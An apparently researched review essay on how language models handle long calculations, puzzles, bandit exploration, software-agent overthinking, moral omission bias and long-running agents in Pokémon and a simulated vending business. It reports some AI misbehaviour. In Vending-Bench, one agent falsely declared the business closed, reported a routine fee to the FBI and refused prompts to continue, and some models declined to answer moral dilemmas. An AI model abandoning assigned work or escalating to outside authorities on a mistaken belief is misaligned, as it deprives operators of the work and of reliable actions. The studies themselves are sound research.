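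Accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, so an earlier mistake did not automatically make later turns wrong.

The decline could have come from the length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate these, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, accuracy was still somewhat lower than at the start, so length caused part of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they added errors. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text treats its own past mistakes as a pattern to follow.

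Making models larger fixed only part of the problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history of earlier turns was correct, but were less accurate when it contained errors. Telling models to check their answers didn't fully solve this, though removing old turns from the prompt helped.

Qwen3's reasoning versions have the same basic design as the models that became less accurate after seeing their own mistakes, but they stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that their training rewarded correct answers. Another is that the software removes earlier reasoning from the conversation, so the model works out each turn afresh. Sinha and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

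Reasoning also made a large difference when the model had to add many numbers in a single reply. Without any written working, even DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 could not manage more than six numbers. With reasoning, these were the largest numbers of steps that models completed at least 80% of the time:

| Model (2025) | Steps in one reply |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
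| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

Adding a list of numbers is easier than Tower of Hanoi in one respect, because a model can add the numbers in any order or in separate groups, while each move in Tower of Hanoi depends on the position left by the one before.

### Sliding puzzles with increasing amounts of help

In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) tested both planning and tracking with the 8-puzzle. Eight numbered tiles sit in a 3×3 grid with one empty square, and the player slides tiles into the gap until they are in order. Every solvable position can be solved in at most 31 moves. Models had to list the tiles they would slide, without running any code. An attempt failed if it included an impossible move, returned to an earlier position or stopped before reaching the goal.

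Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-Thinking each tried the same 50 puzzles with three prompts. The first gave only the rules, the second added worked examples that showed the board after every move, and the third used the examples to demonstrate a simple search method. GPT-5-Thinking solved 8%, 22% and 30% of the puzzles with the three prompts, respectively. GPT-5-mini solved 8% with the rules alone and did worse with the examples. Gemini solved one puzzle under one prompt, and Llama solved none. Gemini failed mainly by making impossible moves, which suggests it had lost track of the tiles.

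After a failure, a model got up to three more attempts, each starting from the last valid position. One version gave no feedback, another described the error, and a third also gave the length of the shortest solution. With the search prompt and the most feedback, GPT-5-Thinking rose from 30% to 68%. Its successful runs took 24 minutes and 49 moves on average, although 21 moves were enough. Gemini reached 18% without feedback, so it evidently benefited just from restarting with a correct board.

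In the last test, the software did most of the tracking. It gave the model the current board, every valid move and the previous move, and asked for the best next move. It then updated the board and called the model again, up to 50 times. No model solved a single puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run, Gemini in 92% and Llama in 86%. GPT-5-mini usually avoided repeating a position, but its valid moves, about 47 on average, reduced the tiles' total distance from their goal positions by only about six moves.

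Schepanowski and Ling take this as evidence of weak planning, and it is stronger evidence than the impossible moves. A model that worked out a full solution on each call and returned the first move of that solution would have reached the goal. But the set-up made loops more likely. Each call started without the plan from the previous call, and the prompt showed only one previous move, so a model could not tell when it had returned to a position from a dozen moves earlier. Asking for only one move may also have encouraged quick guesses. A version that showed all past positions and let the model keep notes would be a fairer test of whether it can plan.

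### Counting squares in a corridor

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) goes further towards testing tracking on its own. It reduces Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, to a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box between them. The player only needs to move in one direction, so the answer is that direction's letter repeated the right number of times.

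DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B tried corridors from 5 to 100 squares long. Accuracy fell once the solution needed more than about 25 moves, and the models failed almost completely on long corridors. Most errors came from miscounting. On longer corridors, the models often repeated the same move or line of reasoning until they reached the 32,768-token limit.

Monti and colleagues also gave GPT-5-mini a classical planner. The model had to describe the corridor in PDDL, and the planner would then find the solution. This helped only modestly. Only seven attempts failed because of PDDL syntax errors. In most of the other failures, GPT-5-mini described the wrong corridor and the planner correctly solved that one instead.

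The January 2026 version of *SokoBench* interprets the drop at 25 moves as a basic limit on planning ahead. The published version's abstract instead suggests that errors build up and the model can't recover from them. That explanation fits the evidence better, since there is nothing to plan in a corridor. The failure may have more in common with miscounting the letters in "strawberry". GPT-5, a larger relative of one of the tested models, had already written a valid lift plan of 1,729 steps, but the PDDL for that task named every floor and passenger, so GPT-5 didn't have to count rows of identical symbols.

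### What newer models do

In October 2026, Ling returned to sliding puzzles with models at least a generation newer. *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (Cheng and Ling, 2026) used 4×4 boards, some with up to three blocked squares. Models had to write the whole solution in one reply, without tools or feedback. The main test had 320 boards whose shortest solutions took 10 to 40 moves, and each model tried every board three times. A harder set had 80 boards whose shortest solutions took 50 or 60 moves.

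| Model | Plans with no illegal move (%) | Legal plans that reached the goal (%) | Extra moves in successful plans | Solved on the harder set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100 | 100 | 8.3 | 100 |
| Fable 5 | 100 | 100 | 9.7 | 100 |
| Opus 5.5 | 100 | 100 | 13.0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.3 | 85.0 | 28.4 | 64.2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 98.2 | 85.7 | 30.5 | 67.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.2 | 63.0 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
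| Haiku 4.5 | 96.6 | 58.0 | 19.8 | 11.7 |

OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 solved every board on every attempt. Astra's plans on the harder set averaged about 126 moves. Across both sets it wrote roughly 62,000 moves, and none of them spoiled a plan. If errors were independent, a model with 99.99% accuracy per move would have almost no chance of doing that. This count covers only the finished answers, and Astra may have corrected mistakes in its reasoning before writing them.

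The weaker models failed mostly by writing legal plans that missed the goal. They may have planned badly, or they may have lost track of where the tiles were. In this test the model gives the direction in which the empty square moves, so a move is legal as long as the empty square stays on the board and out of the blocked squares. A model could therefore lose track of every numbered tile and still write only legal moves. The 8-puzzle test asked for the number of the tile to slide, which exposes tracking mistakes sooner.

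The strongest models still had trouble finding short solutions. Cheng and Ling asked for the shortest solution, but Astra found it in only 27% of attempts on the main set. On the harder set, its 126-move plans were more than twice as long as necessary. These boards all had a shortest solution in which every move brings a tile closer to its place. Many sliding puzzles require moving a tile away from its place first, and Cheng and Ling tested none of those.

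## Tests of choosing between options

In many everyday choices, nobody knows how good an option is until someone tries it, unlike in a sliding puzzle, where the rules contain everything a solver needs to know. Researchers study such choices with the bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A player repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a payoff that usually depends partly on chance. The player learns nothing about the options they don't pick.

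Suppose a player has 100 pulls on three machines that each pay either one dollar or nothing. Machine A pays on 40% of pulls, B on 50% and C on 70%, but the player doesn't know this. They try A and get nothing, try B and win a dollar, then stay with B. Because they never try C, they can expect to finish with about 50 dollars instead of the 70 or so they could expect from playing only C.

Exploration means choosing an option to learn about it, even though another looks better at the moment. Regret measures what a player loses by not choosing the best option every time:

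R = Σ (μ* − μₜ)

μ* is the average payoff of the best option, and μₜ is the average payoff of the option the player chose on turn t. In the example, regret is $0.30 for the one pull on A plus 99 × $0.20 for the pulls on B, or $20.10 in total.

A greedy player always picks the option with the best results so far. This can fail even if the player tries every machine once first. C pays nothing on its first pull 30% of the time, and if B has already paid out, the player will never go back to C.

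The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, avoids this by giving a bonus to options the player has rarely tried. In its usual form, an option's score is its average payoff plus √(2 ln t / n), where t is the total number of pulls and n is the number on that option. If, after ten pulls, A and C have each failed once and B has paid out on four of eight, B scores 0.5 + 0.76 = 1.26, while A and C each score 0 + 2.15, so the rule selects A or C next.

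### Settling too early, or not at all

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of language models on this problem, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The main version had five buttons. One paid out 60% of the time, and each of the others paid out 40% of the time. With a basic prompt and 500 rounds, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best button early on and never returned to it in more than 60% of its runs.

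Some other combinations of model and prompt failed differently. The model pressed all the buttons about equally often and never narrowed them down. This is closer to what happens in the stalled heist. A person watching only the first few rounds might mistake it for careful exploration.

The researchers varied the prompt in five ways, and only one combination worked well. GPT-4 succeeded when the prompt hinted that it should explore, listed each button's average payoff, and let it write out its reasoning. The same prompt failed without the list of averages. This partly supports the explanation that models fail because of inadequate prompting, but the software was also tracking the results and calculating the averages for the model. Krishnamurthy and colleagues warn that such a summary may be hard to produce in more complex situations.

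Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, looked for the causes in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. With ten buttons and 50 turns, the smallest model tried 40% of the buttons on average when it reasoned in writing, and the two larger ones tried 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 25%. The models mostly stopped trying new buttons after about ten turns and kept pressing the best of those they had already tried.

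The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, also copied whatever action appeared most often in the history, even if its reward was low. The researchers wrote artificial histories that repeated one action up to 100 times, and this model chose the most frequent action in as many as 96% of cases. The largest model did so in 14% of cases, though it was still greedy. Schmied and colleagues suspect that the copying comes from training on text prediction. The copying resembles a result from Sinha and colleagues' addition test, where models became less accurate after seeing their own mistakes.

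### Knowing the rule without following it

A model might choose badly because it lacks a good rule. Schmied and colleagues tested this by telling the largest Gemma 2 model to write out the UCB rule, calculate every button's score, and act on the result. They counted its working as correct if the right button got the highest score.

The model's working was correct 87% of the time, but in those cases it pressed the right button only 21% of the time. In 58% of them (64% according to the paper's introduction), it made the greedy choice, pressing the highest-scoring button it had already tried. Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap. Claude showed a similar gap on Sotala's sliding puzzle.

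The gap makes ignorance of the rule an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show why the choice didn't follow from the calculation. The model might have lost track of its result in a long answer, or a tendency to choose familiar options might have outweighed it.

The researchers tried several ways to improve the choices. The simplest was to have the software try every button once at the start. The largest model then came close to matching UCB, so it could use information about the buttons reasonably well, and its main weakness was in collecting that information.

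They also trained the two smaller models with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and training strengthens whatever earned more reward. Regret fell for both. The share of buttons the smallest model tried rose by 12 percentage points, although its exploration got worse before it improved. In histories with few repetitions, its copying of the most frequent action dropped from 70% to 35%, but it still copied too much when the history was very repetitive. Rewarding it for each new button it tried had a larger effect, raising the share of buttons tried from about 50% to 70%.

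The amount of reasoning the model could write during training also affected its performance. Doubling the limit from 256 to 512 tokens brought the smallest model up to the level of the trained 9-billion-parameter model. When the model was trained without writing any reasoning, it barely reached the level it had achieved with reasoning before training.

These gains fit the training-shortfall explanation, because the network's design stayed the same while its rewards changed. The same method worked for tic-tac-toe, where the smallest model went from losing nearly every game against an optimal opponent to drawing on average. But each model was trained on the same kind of game it was tested on, so the experiments don't show whether the gains would carry over to unfamiliar problems.

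### Exploration in newer models

In *Semantic Bandits* (August 2026), Austin, Suleman and Cheung tested three newer models on a simpler problem with three options. They varied the names of the options, which a standard bandit program ignores. Some names were random strings. Others were ranks ("Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest") that either matched the payoffs or had the top and bottom labels swapped. They divided regret by its largest possible value, so 0 means always choosing the best option and 1 means always choosing the worst. The ranges below cover a plain bandit problem, a farming setting and a clothing recommendation setting.

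| Player | Random names | Helpful rank names | Misleading rank names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15–0.16 | 0.00–0.03 | 0.71–0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29–0.47 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.79–1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13–0.15 | 0.17–0.27 |
| UCB | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With random names, Qwen and Gemini did about as well as UCB. With misleading names, OLMo sometimes chose the worst option on every turn because it was named "Highest". Trying that option first was reasonable, since labels are usually informative, but OLMo should then have checked another. The payoffs in these runs had no randomness, so trying another option once would have revealed a better one.

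Gemini handled misleading ranks well, but its regret rose to 0.56 when names in the clothing task suggested the wrong item. All three models explored more when payoffs were negative, even if the differences between options were the same. Austin and colleagues think the models have learned from text what a good score usually looks like, so a negative payoff leads them to try another option.

The software supplied the average payoffs, as it did in the one successful prompt from 2024. The results therefore show that some current models can explore well when software keeps the records for them, and that a suggestive word can stop them from doing so.

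In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) separated collecting evidence from deciding what it means. Their game has four buttons, and each press shows red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show it 50% of the time. A player gets 2 to 15 presses and then has to name the unusual button. On some turns, the software blocks up to three buttons.

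A perfect player would win only 67.8% of the time, because the evidence can be misleading. People and the best model, GPT-5 mini, both averaged about 61%. To find out where a player went wrong, the researchers calculated how often that player would have won by drawing the best conclusion from the presses they had made. Any gap between that rate and the perfect player's came from pressing the wrong buttons.

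Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced losses from bad conclusions by an average of 10.9 percentage points, but it reduced losses from bad button presses by only 3.0 points. Several models drew conclusions as well as people or better. Every model was worse than people at collecting evidence, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one case.

The best strategy in this game is the greedy one of always pressing the available button that looks most likely to be the unusual one. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 chose buttons almost regardless of the evidence, but when it used extended reasoning, the button it pressed late in a 15-press game had a 61% chance of being the unusual one, given what it had seen.

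So models can settle too soon in one game and spread their attention too widely in another. According to the review of earlier work in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), models with extended reasoning behave more like people in simple bandit problems but still struggle to explore deliberately in complex ones. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports that training agents to explore an unfamiliar environment before starting a task made them better at the task.

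### Planning instead of acting

At every step, a software agent faces a similar choice between running a test to see what happens and continuing to reason about what would probably happen. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 3,908 attempts by 19 models to fix real software problems from the SWE-bench Verified collection. They define overthinking as relying on internal reasoning when the agent should be getting information from its environment.

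The study covers three patterns. In analysis paralysis, the agent writes ever longer plans and hardly carries them out. With rogue actions, it sends several dependent actions at once, without waiting to see whether the first worked. In premature disengagement, it stops because it expects a certain result, without checking. Only analysis paralysis is stalling in the ordinary sense. An agent that sends five commands at once is moving too fast, although it is also acting on a guess.

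Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each attempt from 0 to 10 based on its record, without information on whether the fix had worked. A score of 3 or lower meant the agent used feedback appropriately, and a score of 8 or higher meant it ignored its environment completely. Four experts also scored 20 of the attempts, and their scores agreed closely with Claude's.

Each extra point on the score went with a drop in the share of problems solved of about 8 percentage points among reasoning models and about 16 among other models. Reasoning models had higher scores on average, 3.5 compared with 2.2.

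The comparison between models is weak evidence that overthinking causes failure. Smaller models had higher overthinking scores, but they are also worse at programming, which might explain their poor results. An agent that is already stuck may also start writing longer plans because nothing else has worked.

A comparison within one model avoids the first problem. OpenAI's o1, set to use little reasoning, solved 21.0% of the problems. When the researchers ran it twice on each problem and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score, it solved 27.3%. Picking one of the two at random would have given about 21%, so the score helped identify the better attempt. But the score still combined the three patterns, and attempts in which the agent gave up early unsurprisingly tended to fail.

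More reasoning did not make o1 overthink more. Its average overthinking score was slightly lower on the high-reasoning setting (2.43) than on the low one (2.77). It also solved more problems on the high setting (29.1%), but at a cost of $1,400 instead of $400. The important factor seems to be whether the agent checks its reasoning against the environment.

The format for requesting tools made a much larger difference. At first, o1 had to learn the format from instructions in the prompt. When it instead used function calling, a built-in format provided by the model's developer, its average overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05 and it solved 47.7% of the problems. Cuadron and colleagues caution that function calling may not explain the whole improvement, because it helped o1 much less on another benchmark, where its score rose from 36% to 41%. Still, some of the apparent overthinking may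 have come from the awkward way o1 had to request tools.

### A bias towards doing nothing

Doing nothing in a moral dilemma can be a definite choice with its own consequences. People often judge harm from an action more severely than equal harm from a failure to act, which psychologists call omission bias. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared this bias in people and in GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1.

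The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Most also tended to answer "no", whatever the question. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a person on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model may answer "no" when asked whether the person should leave the call to help, then contradict itself by answering "no" when asked whether the person should stay on the call instead.

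In dilemmas based on Reddit posts, rewording a question in this way changed people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points. For the four models, the change ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

The models' apparent generosity also depended on whether it required action. In questions about helping others, they chose the generous option about half the time when it meant changing something, such as quitting a job, and 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. People chose it about half the time in both cases.

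Cheung and colleagues then compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had both biases, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). The version trained only on text prediction did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments. Because the versions share a design and initial training, this is unusually direct evidence that post-training can make a model reluctant to act. However, the comparison covers only one model family and doesn't show which part of the chatbot training was responsible.

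*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, October 2026) presents a larger test of 218 dilemmas, each written in two versions with the same possible outcomes. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer. In the first version, a friend is waiting for permission to end the deer's suffering, and the question is whether to have the friend do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop them. Answering "no" to both questions means leaving things alone each time, although the deer suffers in the first version and dies in the second.

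| Model | "No" to both (%) | "Yes" to both (%) | Same outcome both times (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0 | 0.9 | 44.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0 | 2.3 | 52.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9 | 0.5 | 81.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0 | 4.6 | 84.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3 | 22.7 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o | 6.0 | 8.7 | 85.3 |

In each of three model families, the larger model favoured inaction less than the smaller one. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 4.3 favoured action more often than inaction, so favouring inaction isn't a weakness that all language models share.

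These figures overstate how often the bias appears in ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues chose cases on which models playing five schools of moral philosophy disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to both versions in only 8.3% of cases drawn at random from the full collection. The test also can't distinguish a preference for inaction from the habit of saying "no" that Cheung and colleagues found, because "no" always means doing nothing in these cases.

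Changing the prompt could substantially raise or lower the share of double "no" answers. In the basic test, where models had to answer without writing any reasoning, the share averaged 30% across eight of the models. It fell to 14% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and to 21% when it asked the model to state a moral principle first. It rose to 40% when the model had to give a tentative answer and then argue against it. Lee and colleagues suggest that models tend to defend an early preference for inaction once they have written it down.

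The better prompts also led models to answer "yes" to both more often, so some of the bias changed direction instead of disappearing. One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, got much worse when asked for a principle, from 49% to 90%. More generally, *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) found that prompting models to make rational decisions reduced their biases.

A firm "no" is still an answer, unlike the endless comparison of routes in the heist. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* comes closer to measuring indecision. It asked two models 1,000 times whether to pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley in the trolley problem. GPT-4o avoided a clear answer 26.1% of the time, for example by discussing how complex such choices are. The reasoning model o1-mini did so 0.7% of the time. But on a related dilemma about pushing a man off a footbridge, o1-mini refused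 to answer at all 33.1% of the time.

The study notes that withholding a yes or no may be a reasonable response to a hard moral question. In other cases, the reluctance is shallow. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* found that ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet occasionally declined to choose, saying they were AIs without preferences. The researchers responded with a standard follow-up that told the model to pick one of the options.

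### When asking is the right decision

A question back to the user can be stalling, or it can prevent an expensive mistake. A simple rule from decision theory helps to tell them apart. Let p be the chance that the model's best guess is wrong, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of asking. If the user's answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

p × L > c

Suppose an agent organising the dinner for forty is about to pay a non-refundable deposit of $1,000, and there is a 10% chance that it has the wrong date. The expected loss is $100, so a short delay to check the date is worthwhile. If the agent is unsure which napkin colour the host wants, it should probably choose one and tell the host. In the heist, the chance of being wrong, p, is close to zero because the user will accept any route.

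Asking the user also makes sense only if the user is the right source for the answer. To find out whether a test passes, a software agent should run it, which is quicker and more reliable than asking. The same question can be sensible in a chat where the model has no tools to check.

Models also make the opposite mistake and continue without information they need. Sapio (2026), in *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*, describes a test at Carnegie Mellon University in which Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini received medical cases without the supporting images. In 18% of cases they invented a diagnosis based on assumptions about the patient's demographic group, when they should have pointed out that the image was missing.

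A test that counts needless questions should also check whether the model asks necessary ones. Otherwise, a model that never asks anything would get full marks, even if it diagnoses patients from scans that were never provided. A better test would use pairs of requests that are identical except that one leaves out an essential detail. The model should act on the complete request and ask about the incomplete one. Testing both would also show whether telling an agent to continue without asking removes only needless questions or useful ones too.

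## Long-running agents in games, businesses and open-ended work

An agent that runs for days has to make plans, choose between them, carry them out and keep going, often with nobody to correct it. Researchers and hobbyists have watched language models attempt this in video games, in simulated and real businesses, and on open-ended goals such as raising money for charity. These trials are closer than puzzles to the situations users complain about, but they are harder to interpret because an agent can fail for reasons that have little to do with planning, such as misreading the screen.

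### Claude's first attempts at Pokémon Red

Pokémon Red is a children's game in which the player explores towns and caves, trains creatures to fight, and must win eight badges to reach the final battles. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, one of its employees began livestreaming the model's attempts to play the game. At each step Claude analysed the situation in writing, often for several paragraphs, then sent a command to the game.

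The scaffold gave Claude a lot of help. Claude could keep notes in a knowledge base, and a second copy of the model criticised how it maintained them. According to *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*, the software also supplied a navigation tool and text taken from the game's memory, so Claude didn't have to read everything off the screen.

*So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* reports that Claude still got stuck on its second attempt at the game. It took 78 hours to get through Mt. Moon, a cave with only a few levels, while an average player finishes the whole game in about 26 hours. Claude kept trying to talk to trainers it had already beaten, searched solid walls for exits, and took a short route that led nowhere instead of the longer one that led out. The attempt ended after 35,000 steps, with two badges. Claude needed to talk to a character called Bill,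 but it kept circling the same buildings and wrote that the game might be broken.

For the third attempt, the developer added short-term and long-term note files, which improved Claude's navigation. Then Claude lost a battle, and the game sent it back to a healing centre it had visited before entering the Mt. Moon cave. Claude wrongly concluded that it had already beaten Mt. Moon and deleted its notes on the route. More storage could not have prevented this, because Claude was mistaken about where it was.

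A regular viewer quoted in the post thought Claude also handled goals badly, because it could train its creatures or move forward but not both at once. He guessed that it would have got ten times further if a person had offered guidance once an hour. Nobody tested this guess, but if he was right, Claude could handle most individual steps and mainly needed someone to notice when it was off course.

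People get stuck in this game too. One commenter remembered failing to leave the first room at age eight or nine, because the way out is to stand on a carpet and press down. But a stuck child can ask someone or look up the answer, which Claude wasn't allowed to do. The commenter proposed judging Claude's memory, vision and executive function (setting goals and priorities) separately, and guessed that its executive function might be as good as a person's.

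### From Opus 4.5 to a finished game

*A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* follows three later models, the last of which finished the game in May 2026.

| Model | How far it got | Worst obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (second attempt) | Two badges in 35,000 steps | 78 hours in Mt. Moon; never talked to Bill |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Victory Road, the last cave | 50,000 steps in an office building; 112,000 in a mansion |
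| Claude Opus 4.6 | Victory Road, in about 30,000 steps | Months on its boulder puzzles |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Finished the game | Nearly a day on one boulder puzzle |

Opus 4.5 was better at recognising when it was repeating itself, but that didn't always help. In the office building, it needed a key card that lay on the ground. It treated items on the ground as worthless and usually missed them, although the scaffold labelled them. It spent weeks rechecking each floor of the building, then one day picked up the card for no apparent reason.

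Its notes worked better in a wildlife park called the Safari Zone, where it searched systematically and finished in about 8,000 steps. But it left behind a set of gold teeth that it would later need to trade for the ability to push boulders. It had mentioned that ability earlier, so this looks like a failure to plan far ahead. When it went back for the teeth, it used its notes to get there quickly.

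In the mansion, Opus 4.5 could not work out which switches opened which barriers, and it kept writing down wrong answers. Wrong notes are a recurring problem in these runs. *On getting unstuck* lists several beliefs that Claude recorded as facts and then acted on. It once mistook a pair of tables for a lift, and once decided that it had to let all its creatures faint to escape Mt. Moon. Keeping a notebook helps an agent remember, but it also preserves the agent's errors after the evidence for them has left the context window.

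In Victory Road, the player has to push boulders onto floor switches. According to the account of the winning run, neither Opus 4.5 nor 4.6 could see the switches, but a commenter who had followed the runs disagreed. By the commenter's account, Opus 4.6 often noticed that one tile looked different but dismissed it as decoration or an item. Sometimes it thought of finding the switch before moving any boulders, then got distracted by a ladder. It once wrote down what a switch looked like, which helped with the next puzzles until it deleted the note while tidying its memory. If the commenter is right, vision, memory and judgment all contributed to the long delay, so the delay doesn't measure any one of them alone.

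Opus 4.7 recognised the switches without zooming in, although the developer had given it a tool for that and another for saving screenshots. It could also send longer sequences of button presses in a single step, so its step count isn't comparable with those of earlier models. In other ways it had less help, because the developer had removed the critic, the visual hints and much of the general advice in the prompt. The scaffold still marked which tiles the model could walk on.

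The post attributes the win to many small improvements. Opus 4.7 gave up on failing tactics sooner, which helped inside a puzzle but wasted time when it left a cave it could have finished. For example, it left one dark tunnel to fetch a light that human players need, although the scaffold already showed it where it could walk. Like a bandit player who never settles on a machine, it had to judge when it had tried the current option long enough.

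Opus 4.7 may also have been lucky. None of its creatures could learn Dig, a move that lets the player escape from a cave. Earlier versions had used Dig when they were confused and undone hours of progress. Nobody appears to have run the older models with the newest scaffold, since a full game is long and expensive. We therefore can't tell how much of Opus 4.7's success came from the model, the scaffold or luck.

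### Gemini's helpers and a run on vision alone

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the sister game, Pokémon Blue, a year before Claude finished Red. BusinessGhana's *Gemini has beaten Pokémon Blue* notes that a software engineer with no connection to Google set up the run, using a different scaffold from Claude's. His software included a minimap, data on which tiles were walkable, and helper agents with prepared prompts for finding paths and solving boulder puzzles. The prepared prompts gave Gemini help with planning, since a person had already decided which problems needed a specialist.

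Gemini has since finished the game with less and less help. In early 2026, it finished without the minimap, the prepared helpers or the tile data, though it could still write programs to find paths. Newer models therefore didn't need some of the earlier help, but this doesn't show how Gemini 2.5 Pro would have done without it in 2025.

Anthropic later announced that Claude Fable 5 had completed FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red, using vision alone. The blogger who set out to replicate this run notes that Anthropic published no step count, cost or number of attempts. In VideoGameBench, an academic test that gives models raw screenshots of games in real time, the best models had completed only 0.48% of the games. A real-time game keeps running while a model thinks, so that score partly measures speed.

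Finishing Pokémon is better evidence of a model's persistence and execution than of its planning, because every model that has played the game was also trained on text about it, and that text contained much of the overall plan. Walkthroughs are all over the internet, and the first Gemini run passed one town easily because the model recalled that the exit lay behind a tree it could cut down. Training does seem to have taught the models little about how to solve individual puzzles.

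### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether agents stay on track in a task whose individual steps are very easy. The agent runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and has to find suppliers, order goods by email, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Another model, GPT-4o, writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula that includes prices, weather and the day of the week determines sales.

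At each step, the model received the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history. It could also save notes in three kinds of storage and send instructions to a sub-agent that operated the machine. A run lasted for 2,000 messages, or ended early if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Each model did five runs, and one person did the task once, for five hours. Net worth includes cash and unsold stock.

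| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $420 | 473 | 65 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 108 |

The differences between runs of the same model matter more here than the averages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run. In its best run, it tracked stock and daily sales and worked out that it sold more at weekends, which the human player had missed. The best run shows that the model was able to run the business, so its failures in other runs need another explanation.

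Most failures began with a small misunderstanding. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent assumed that the goods had arrived on the morning of that date, although they sometimes came later in the day. When the sub-agent reported that there was nothing to stock, the agent treated the error as a crisis instead of checking again later.

Claude's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. It misread the rules and thought that ten days without sales would end the business, so it wrote to nonexistent executives to say it was closing. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. It repeatedly answered the scaffold's prompts to continue its mission by saying that there was no business left to run. In o3-mini's worst run, the model began describing its tool requests in words instead of sending them in the required format,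 and it accomplished nothing for about 1,300 messages.

A reminder to continue was not enough to restart these agents. They had lost track of the situation, and their own earlier messages kept the false version in their context. Wrong answers in the history similarly made models less accurate in Sinha and colleagues' addition test. The agents rarely recovered, but one running Gemini 2.0 Flash did. It declared that its business had failed and produced hundreds of messages of complaint, then began to narrate its situation as a story. While narrating, it worked out from the date on an old email that the goods had arrived, and it started selling again.

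Stalling also occurred without a crisis. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee, GPT-4o mini did not sell more and seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day. It may have had less reason to act because waiting no longer cost money, but five runs of one small model are weak evidence.

### Whether the agents ran out of memory

Backlund and Petersson concluded that growing input length could not fully explain why agents break down. They compared the day each model's 30,000-token history filled up with the day its sales stopped, and found a correlation of only 0.167 across nine models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its history was full, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before.

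That correlation depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling after 25 days but did not fill its history until day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.8. Even this would not show that a full window causes breakdowns, because agents that do more each day fill their histories sooner and may also differ in skill. Averages for nine models can't separate these influences.

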